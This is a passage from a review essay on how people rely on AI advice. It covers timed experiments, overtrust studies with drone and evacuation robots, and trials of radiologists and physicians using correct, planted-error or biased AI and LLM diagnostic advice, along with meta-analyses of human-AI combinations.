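Swaroop and colleagues also split the volunteers into two equal groups according to how often they accepted flawed advice. People who over-relied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, with or without timers, and they tended to answer faster. Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who over-relied.

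Only the less reliant half achieved complementarity, with or without timers. This result follows partly from how the groups were defined, because people who accept flawed advice less often are bound to score better. But the pattern mostly held when the researchers sorted people by their reliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten.

Participants in the mixture group saw the advice first on some puzzles and had to answer first on others. On hard, timed puzzles, over-reliant participants scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others were about as accurate either way, and faster with the advice first. A program could perhaps learn within minutes which users should answer first. However, the researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis and have not tested such a program.

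The mixture group's results also raise a problem for selective advice of the kind Noti and Chen tested. Without timers, its members over-relied on advice shown first more than people who saw such advice on every puzzle, though this difference disappeared with timers. People may give more weight to advice they see less often, including when it is wrong.

### Where extra seconds help

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 people to predict from ten facts whether a student had passed a class. They fixed the time spent on each case at 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. They told participants that the AI advising them was 85% accurate, and reversed the AI's correct prediction in eight of the 36 test cases.

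People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the AI on about 10% of the other cases regardless of how much time they had, so extra time made them better at noticing errors, not just more likely to disagree. The estimate is imprecise, and the researchers had chosen reversed cases that people should have been able to get right.

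If extra time helps most when the AI is wrong, it makes sense to give people more time when the AI is unsure. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 479 people and an AI that lacked three of the ten facts. One group got 25 seconds for each case where the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for each of the rest. A second group got the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low. Two other groups got the same average time, which was divided equally among cases for one group and at random for the other.

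The AI advice made almost no difference to overall accuracy. The four groups with advice scored between 61.0% and 61.9%, the AI scored 60%, and people without advice scored 61.9%. But the unaided group had 25 seconds for every case, while the others averaged 17.5, so the advice may have saved time without reducing accuracy.

The gain was on cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. People who saw the confidence label got 43.8% of these right, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with advice. People with no advice got 61.8% right, so seeing the AI's answer made people considerably less accurate on these cases, even when they had 25 seconds and a warning that its confidence was low.

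Without the label, the uneven timing may have backfired. People agreed with the AI on 84% of its high-confidence cases, compared with 88% in the groups whose timing did not depend on the AI's confidence. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people underestimated the AI because they spent most of their time on its worst predictions.

### Hurrying does not always mean following

In an answer-first protocol, time pressure can apply to a person's first answer or to their review of the AI's suggestion. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time for each stage separately, using tasks on spatial reasoning and estimating counts. People followed the AI more when they had longer to consider its suggestion. The effect of having more or less time for the first answer depended on the task.

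A single habit could explain both this result and the apparently opposite one from Swaroop and colleagues. People in a hurry may settle for whichever answer they already have, which is the AI's if the advice came first and their own if they answered first. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because over-reliance in Swaroop and colleagues' answer-first group rose slightly with the timers, which applied to both stages.

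Time pressure also seems to make people rely more on AI without lowering their confidence. In a pathology experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), average agreement with the AI's estimates rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1, while confidence hardly changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. The agreement scale doesn't distinguish between right and wrong advice, so the rise could have improved or reduced accuracy.

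*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared time pressure with the threat of losing money. The 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI's verdict and answered again. A right answer earned 50 cents. For some reviews, participants also lost 80 cents if they were wrong, and for others they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

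The researchers expected the threat of a loss to make people more careful, but people who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT became slightly worse both at accepting right advice and at resisting wrong advice. The time limit made that group significantly worse at both. Participants normally took about 30 seconds per review, but with a 30-second limit they took 20, so they hurried even when they had time left.

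In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning questions and an optional chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. People consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first of three studies, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The second study added time pressure, which reduced accuracy. Correct chatbot answers made up for some of that loss, while incorrect answers still lowered accuracy.

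Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Based on the first study's figures, though, the chatbot would improve overall accuracy if it was right more than 37.5% of the time, a low threshold. It is more worrying that using the chatbot made people surer of their answers even when it had misled them, because people who feel sure have less reason to check.

### A random adviser and a missile

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 students and 423 online volunteers to imagine directing armed drones. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each photograph marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After they answered,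 a robot gave its opinion, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire.

The robot disagreed with participants in half the rounds, whether or not they were right. When it disagreed, the students reversed their identifications 58.3% of the time and the online volunteers 67.3%. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% among the students and from 65.0% to 41.3% among the volunteers. Over all 12 rounds, accuracy fell about half as much, because people nearly always kept their answers when the robot agreed.

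The robot's appearance mattered little. Students reacted the same way to a life-sized humanoid as to its projection on a wall. Online, a talking humanoid persuaded people in 67.9% of disagreements, compared with 65.1% for a machine that only displayed text.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The outcomes support that description, but deferring to the robot was far more defensible as a strategy. The researchers had introduced the robot as a partner that would make an independent assessment. It was scripted to say that it could be wrong, but participants never learned whether its answers or their own were right. The online volunteers rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. People also deferred selectively. Those who changed their minds had started with an average confidence of about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who did not.

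The researchers suggest that participants might have worked out from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. But six disagreements in twelve rounds were weak evidence of a fault. If a participant was right 70% of the time and expected the robot to be right 85% of the time, with independent errors, they would expect about four disagreements on average and a nearly one-in-four chance of six or more.

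Participants also had no way to check the symbol again, because it was gone by the final photograph, which stayed up for as long as they wanted. The experiment is a good test of whether people defer when they are unsure and have no other information, but it gives little evidence about whether they would skip a check that was available.

The students received course credit and the volunteers a flat $4.50, so participants had no money at stake on their answers. But they saw pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike, and they reported taking the task seriously. They were also less willing to reverse their answer when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies, as one would expect if they thought killing civilians was the worse mistake.

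### A robot in a staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, used smoke instead of pictures. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the 42 volunteers, mostly college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. With some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. With several others, it stopped, and a researcher said it had broken down.

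While the volunteers sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway the volunteers had come in through with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers opened the door and saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in.

According to the institute, all the volunteers followed the robot, however badly it had performed earlier. Robinette gave a slightly different count in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016): 37 followed it, two waited with it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. Both accounts can be right if the five who didn't follow the robot were in sessions where it also made obvious errors during the fire. The institute says people questioned the robot only in those sessions. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room with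 furniture blocking the way.

Heading for the dark room was plainly a mistake, but heading for the back exit may not have been. That route led away from the smoke, and a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting could still direct people to an exit correctly. News that the robot had broken down was a better reason to doubt it than its getting lost earlier.

The volunteers may not have been relying on the robot's judgement. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers had told them the experiment was testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room. The paper acknowledges that the volunteers may have sensed no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Each volunteer also had no crowd to follow.

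The researchers had expected a different result because of on-screen evacuations, which proved a poor guide to what people did in a corridor. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way through a virtual maze and choose whether to use a robot as a guide. The institute says that people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. The researchers suspect that the robot became an "authority figure" in the smoke.

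### What a laboratory clock leaves out

In the timed experiments, being slow cost people very little.

| Experiment | Cost of a slow answer | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | Fewer puzzles finished | A smaller chance of a $3 prize for the best score |
| Rastogi and colleagues | None, because the researchers fixed the time | Part of a bonus of about $1 |
| Haduong and Smith, time limit | A 50-cent bonus | The same 50 cents |

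These experiments can measure how well people check AI advice when they hurry, but not whether they choose the right amount of checking. That depends on how much is lost with each minute of delay, and the researchers either fixed the time or attached almost no penalty to using more of it. A timer also runs at the same speed for everyone, whereas delay in an emergency department harms some patients far more than others. Waiting there can also bring new evidence, while an alien patient's symptoms don't change.

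The volunteers were also new to their tasks and were not responsible for patients. Swaroop and colleagues say they do not know whether experts would react to time pressure in the same way. An experiment closer to clinical work would deduct money for every second a case waited, at a rate that depended on a condition the participant had to guess. Anyone who spent the same time on every case would then lose money, and the researchers could measure how far people's checking fell short of the best policy.

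## Experiments with doctors on test cases

Doctors know things that students and online volunteers don't, so they ought to be better at noticing when an AI is wrong. Researchers test this with old scans or written descriptions of patients whose diagnosis has already been agreed. No patient's care depends on the answers, so the researchers can give doctors bad advice on purpose.

### Wrong advice about images

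Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced scored 82.3% and 45.5%.

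These figures are strong evidence of automation bias, but they also show under-reliance, since even the least experienced readers rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. Over all 40 images, the least experienced group got about 62% right and the most experienced about 71%, while a reader who accepted every suggestion would have got 70%.

If the AI had been wrong on only two images and the readers had behaved the same way, the most experienced group would have scored about 80% and the AI 95%, and nearly all of the group's errors would have come from rejecting correct suggestions. Every reader saw a suggestion on every image, so nobody knows how many of the mistakes they would have made without one.

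In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients who were struggling to breathe. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and were right 73.0% of the time without AI advice. Advice from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it.

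The researchers had deliberately biased other models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Highlighting should have exposed the problem, because it often fell on parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis, but accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level. As Fok and Weld would predict, clinicians gained little from an explanation that did not let them verify the answer.

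If only some of a hospital's patients triggered a bias like this, advice without explanations would lower average accuracy once those patients made up more than about 20% of the total. But the average is a poor guide, because the harm would always fall on the same group, such as patients over 80.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The history improved their readings, but the AI's predictions did not, on average. Confident predictions made the readings better, while uncertain ones made them worse.

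Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence although both came from the same image, just as the doctor in the first section counts one faint patch twice. The radiologists took slightly longer with the AI as well. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, it is usually better to send a case to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Rajpurkar's later proposal to separate the two roles follows the same reasoning.

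### Who benefits

Experience is a poor way for a hospital to pick the doctors who will use AI advice well. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays. Years of practice, specialist training in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists the AI would help, and less accurate radiologists did not consistently gain more than accurate ones. How much the AI helped depended much more on whether it was right.

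This seems to conflict with the mammogram experiment, in which the most experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong. But experience can protect a doctor from bad advice without making her benefit more overall. Doctors also benefit when the AI corrects their mistakes, and an expert makes fewer mistakes and may be more reluctant to accept the corrections.

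Experience seems to matter more when a study includes a wider range of it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested 28 doctors, seven at each of four levels from newly trained physicians to consultants in blood diseases. Each diagnosed five patients alone, then saw ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and then saw its reasoning. The less experienced doctors improved significantly and the specialists did not, but with seven doctors per group, the study could have detected only a large effect. When the AI's answer left out the right disease, doctors often did not improve and sometimes did worse.

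Medical students are even more vulnerable to wrong advice. *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* (Solan, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which misleading explanations made junior medical students less accurate, while correct ones did not help significantly more than no explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced primary care doctors did. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that an expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows, whereas a novice may treat it as part of the evidence.

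### Giving doctors a chatbot

Radiology programs usually answer one narrow question, but a language model can discuss a whole case, so researchers began to test whether doctors reason better with one. In the best-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. For each case, each physician listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then gave a final diagnosis and the next steps they would take.

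Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. They also took 519 seconds per case, compared with 565, but both differences could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which critics of keeping doctors in charge often cite.

The AI's lead over the unaided doctors is uncertain. Goh and colleagues ran GPT-4 only three times on the six cases, and its true lead could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points. They had refined its instructions beforehand, while the doctors who used GPT-4 had to work out for themselves what to ask. The scoring also rewarded thorough answers, which a chatbot can write within seconds. It gave up to 12 points for the evidence for and against the three diagnoses and only two for the final diagnosis.

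Goh and colleagues suggested two remedies: teaching doctors to use chatbots, and building good instructions into the software. Later trials took up both ideas.

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 58 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in AI. Those who could use GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those who could not, and the two groups took about the same time. Because everyone in the trial had the training, the result measures what the chatbot adds for trained doctors. It doesn't show that untrained doctors would have gained less, although the researchers present it as an argument for training. The unaided doctors also scored far lower than their American counterparts, which left more room for improvement.

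GPT-4o alone outscored the doctors who used it by 11.5 points, but LUMS, the university where Qazi works, says that doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed. Doctors could have achieved complementarity by recognising such cases and deferring to the AI on the others.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, changed the software instead. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 US physicians in this trial, which the first section also discusses, 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering and 43 answered first. The 75% comparison figure in the table below is the average score of those 43 doctors before they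 saw the AI's analysis.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead that doctors gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% | About 10% |
| Qazi and colleagues, trained doctors | 43% | 71% | 83% | About 70% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% | About 60% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | About 80% |

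The later trials show augmentation, which Goh and colleagues did not find. Sánchez concludes in a review that AI has not improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but bases this only on Goh and colleagues' trial. None of these trials shows complementarity, though in Everett and colleagues' trial the AI did only slightly better than the doctors who used it, and the difference could be due to chance.

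Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement, because they used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues and the AI alone did about equally well in both trials. But about 39% of their participants used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% of Goh and colleagues'. The two results are also closer than they first appear, because Goh and colleagues' data are compatible with a gain of up to 8 points, and the doctors who answered first in the later trial gained 6.8. A trial that randomly gave doctors either an ordinary chatbot or the redesigned one would show how much the design matters.

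Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first took an average of 631 seconds per case, and those who answered first took 688, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the form that would affect a patient most. When the doctors who answered first then saw the AI's analysis, their scores on those parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

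### When the AI is no better than a search

Doctors who answer a case twice may improve just because they have thought about it for longer or looked something up. The 2026 ALLIANCE trial shows how large that improvement can be. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model program certified for medical use in the European Union, with 82 doctors in Germany and Norway. Only about a quarter of them were rheumatologists. Each doctor diagnosed three patients with rheumatic diseases, such as Cogan syndrome, which can damage sight and hearing.

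MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that doctors using an AI program put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for doctors using their usual resources. The program alone also scored 33.3%. But doctors who used it were faster, taking 94 seconds per case compared with 206 for the others.

*AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports that the two groups scored 22.2% and 23.3% before they used any tools. Without the comparison group, the researchers might have credited the program with an 11-point improvement that ordinary searching also produced. In Everett and colleagues' study, the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis could likewise have improved partly because they took a second look. A second look can't explain the higher scores of the doctors who saw the analysis first, because they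 answered only once.

If accuracy stays the same, saving 112 seconds per case is a benefit, especially when other patients are waiting. Yesil Science considers the time saving dangerous because doctors make the same mistakes faster, but overconfidence is a better reason to worry. Among doctors who used the program, average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while accuracy rose only from 22% to 33%. A doctor who is too sure may not order the test that would show she is wrong. But doctors who used ordinary resources were overconfident too, so the program may not be the cause.

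The same research group had found complementarity among students a year earlier. In Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues' *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 34 students using ChatGPT-4o put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without it and 71.6% for the chatbot alone.

The students' lead over ChatGPT came from one of the three cases, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT diagnosed her correctly in only 17.6% of conversations and usually suggested juvenile arthritis instead. Using it reduced the share of students who diagnosed her correctly from 73.5% to 52.9%, and they still did better than ChatGPT only because not all of them adopted its answer. ChatGPT's totals imply that it was right in 67 of 68 conversations about the other two patients, while the students ended up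 right in 61.

Two students kept the correct diagnosis after asking ChatGPT one question about the age limit for juvenile arthritis. Under the theory of checking, quick, decisive checks like this are worth making. Overall, though, students with the chatbot took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the others, perhaps partly because the chatbot group had to answer every case twice.

### Explanations, reports and consultations

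*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone. The diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but both of these gains could be due to chance.

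Radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time, while those who saw only a diagnosis followed between 25% and 31% of the wrong ones. The reasoning therefore did not make wrong advice easier to reject, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists tell right advice from wrong. Their data support a different explanation, which is that the instructions to write out its reasoning also made GPT-4 more accurate. It was right in 80% of cases in that format, 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list and only the first item was counted.

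In one analysis that adjusted for the difference in the AI's accuracy, radiologists still did better with the reasoning. But when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list, compared with 77.6% for those working alone. That analysis leaves out the cases where the format might have mattered most. The clearest difference is that radiologists who saw the list followed its top diagnosis in at least 63% of the cases where it was wrong. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

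A specialist's assessment also includes more than a diagnosis. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, on the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two of nine general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with AMIE and one without. Subspecialists who did not know which cardiologist had used AMIE preferred the assessment made with it for 46.7% of patients and the one made without it for 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it, and found important content missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

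This is good evidence of augmentation, although the trial had only nine doctors and no arm in which AMIE worked alone. Reviewers may also favour longer answers, which leave less out, and some complained of excessive detail. The cardiologists said AMIE saved time on about half the patients and caused delays on 18.7%, but these are their own impressions.

The cardiologists' comments show what a person can add. AMIE was given written reports without dates, and it treated two measurements of one patient's heart function as contradictory. A cardiologist found in the chart that the patient had been treated between the two tests. AMIE also invented an abnormality of the heart muscle in one case and withdrew it when the cardiologist asked about it. In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists reported an invented detail that was likely to matter clinically, though they could report only those they noticed.

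In a real consultation, the doctor must first gather the information. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and suggested questions and examinations. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's final three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctor's first choice was right in 57% with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

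Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. On these figures, about eight of them would put the correct diagnosis on the list for one extra patient, and together they would add slightly less than the length of one ordinary consultation. That would be worthwhile for many clinics. But the researchers chose difficult cases and barred the doctors from using any other resources, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller. At least one author is also affiliated with the assistant's maker.

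The assistant also ran during the unaided consultations, with its output hidden from the doctors, which allowed an unusually fair measure of over-reliance. When its main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis, compared with 38.8% of those who could not. The 17-point difference is the best estimate of the harm the advice did, but it could be due to chance.

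### Planted errors in written cases

In Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

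That average probably understates how much each error mattered. If the scores on the three unaltered cases were the same in both groups, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. Consulting the chatbot was also optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Wrong advice still affected these doctors despite their training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

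The trial also cannot show that flawed advice was worse than no advice, because every doctor had access to advice. In the earlier Pakistani trial, trained doctors without a chatbot scored only 43%. The cases and doctors may have differed too much for a direct comparison, but it is quite possible that advice with errors in half the cases still left doctors better off than no advice would have.

A warning about doubtful advice seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a similar trial in which 72 trained doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw neither.

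The traffic light may work less well on mistakes that models make themselves. It was tested on errors that researchers had inserted into ChatGPT's answers, so there was no particular reason for other models to make the same ones. Without such tampering, similar models often make the same mistakes, as Steyvers and colleagues found with image recognition. A panel of models could then give a wrong recommendation a green light, and doctors who had learned to trust the light might check less than before.

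### When outcomes contradict the AI

In daily practice, doctors sometimes see what happens to their patients and might learn from it that an AI is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 people who said they were doctors. Each participant decided whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 fictional patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered.

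In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled barely sensitive | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 100% for the most recoveries |
| Drug works: effectiveness rating out of 100 | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Drug is useless: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | No benefit from treating anyone |
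| Drug is useless: effectiveness rating out of 100 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels were harmful in the first experiment. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the patients labelled highly sensitive would recover but only 48% of the others, or five fewer in every 30. Feedback is also slow to correct this kind of error, because the doctors treated fewer of the patients with the unfavourable label and so saw less evidence that the label was wrong.

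Vinas and colleagues conclude that doctors struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI. This conclusion is a little harsh when applied to the labels. A typical doctor in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. The recovery rates of two groups this small could easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance alone. A doctor who started with some trust in the AI and had no information about its accuracy could reasonably have kept part of that trust.

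The doctors had less excuse for overrating the useless drug. Each could compare about 35 treated patients with 25 untreated ones, which was ample evidence that the drug had nothing like the effect she reported. The experiments can't show whether the AI caused this mistake, because no group worked without the labels. In both experiments, the ratings for highly sensitive patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Doctors may have reported that number and ignored the patients who recovered untreated. If so, more feedback would not help much unless it also compared recovery with and without the drug.

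### What these experiments can measure

By planting errors in the AI's advice, researchers can measure how much doctors gain from right advice and lose from wrong advice. The net effect in a hospital also depends on how often the AI is wrong there. If right advice raises accuracy by G points and wrong advice lowers it by L, advice helps on average when the AI's error rate is below G ÷ (G + L). Experimenters choose the error rate, so the overall score from an experiment in which the AI is wrong in half the cases is a poor guide to the effect of a program that is wrong in one case in twenty.

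G and L may themselves depend on the error rate, so putting a realistic rate into the formula is not enough either. Doctors who see an error in every third case have reason to become suspicious, but if they see one in every hundred, they may stop checking the advice, and each error could then do more harm than it did in the experiment.

L also depends on which cases contain the errors. It will be large if researchers plant errors in cases that doctors would otherwise get right. Real errors may fall more often on difficult cases. Doctors might have got these wrong anyway, so bad advice would do less harm, but they are also less able to catch the mistake. To estimate L for a real program, researchers would need a sample of its errors and doctors' unaided answers to the same cases.

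With written cases, researchers can give many doctors the same patient and know the right answer, which doctors in a clinic often don't learn until much later, if at all. Researchers can then tell whether a doctor was right to override the AI's advice. But someone has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and written down the findings, so a high score for an AI working alone on such a case partly reflects that person's work. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, chatbots did far worse when members of the public had to describe the problem themselves.

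Experiments can also put doctors in artificial conditions. Medical Economics reports that, on 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

The AI can also change between the experiment and when doctors use it in practice. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* used ChatGPT's advice on one written case. Until August 2023, the chatbot consistently advised sending the patient to the emergency department. By May 2024, it sometimes recommended an urgent stress test within two or three days instead. Newer models have since replaced nearly all those used in these trials.

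As in the experiments with timers, delay harmed no patients. Goh and colleagues told participants to put the quality of their answers ahead of finishing all the cases. Doctors in these trials often spent eight to eleven minutes on a case, and an emergency doctor might not have that long. A wrong first diagnosis on a test case is also final, whereas a doctor on a ward might correct it after the next blood test. Trials with real patients are needed to show whether better scores lead to better health.

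## Pooled results from hundreds of experiments

Each experiment has its own task, AI and participants, so no single result can show what usually happens when people get advice. A meta-analysis averages many results, but it must first put them on a common scale, because one team may count scans read correctly while another measures the error in a price estimate. The usual scale is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the groups), with a small correction for small samples. If g is 0.5 in favor of people with AI, their average is half a standard deviation higher than that of people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would then do better than about 69% of people working alone.

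The same g can represent very different practical gains. An improvement of five percentage points is a g of 0.5 if people's scores typically vary by ten points, but 1.0 if they vary by five.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many tested several versions of an AI or several measures of success, so the analysis included 370 effect sizes. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), with an effect size of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with an effect size of −0.23, so they did not achieve complementarity.

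The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. The pair beat people working alone by 0.46 when people outscored the AI, but fell 0.54 below the AI when the AI outscored people. The seven medical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed fit this pattern. In all four where doctors fell short of complementarity, the AI was more accurate than the unaided doctors.

The shortfall that Vaccaro and colleagues call a performance loss is a loss only in comparison with the AI alone. People with AI help improved on their own unaided scores by 0.46 where the AI was worse than they were and by 0.74 where it was better, although in the second case they still scored lower than the AI.

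One team in the sample used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate at both. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while people classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with it. Following the AI in a random 78% of disagreements would also give a score of 69% on the reviews. On the birds, choosing at random when to follow it would give a score between 73% and 81%. People must therefore have had some ability to tell good advice from bad when they classified birds, but the review scores show no sign of it. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI on it.

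The overall figure of −0.23 depends on which tasks researchers chose. Averages of 0.46 and −0.54 combine to roughly −0.23 if the AI was stronger in about seven comparisons out of ten. With more expert participants, the average could have been positive even if people had used advice in the same way.

A small part of the shortfall may also come from the method. Whichever scores higher in an experiment, the human or the AI, has probably had some luck. That score therefore tends to overstate true ability, and the pair is compared with a score that is too high. This matters most when the human and the AI are almost equally good.

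### A meta-analysis run by AI agents

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the pooled analysis for generative AI and had AI agents do nearly all the work.

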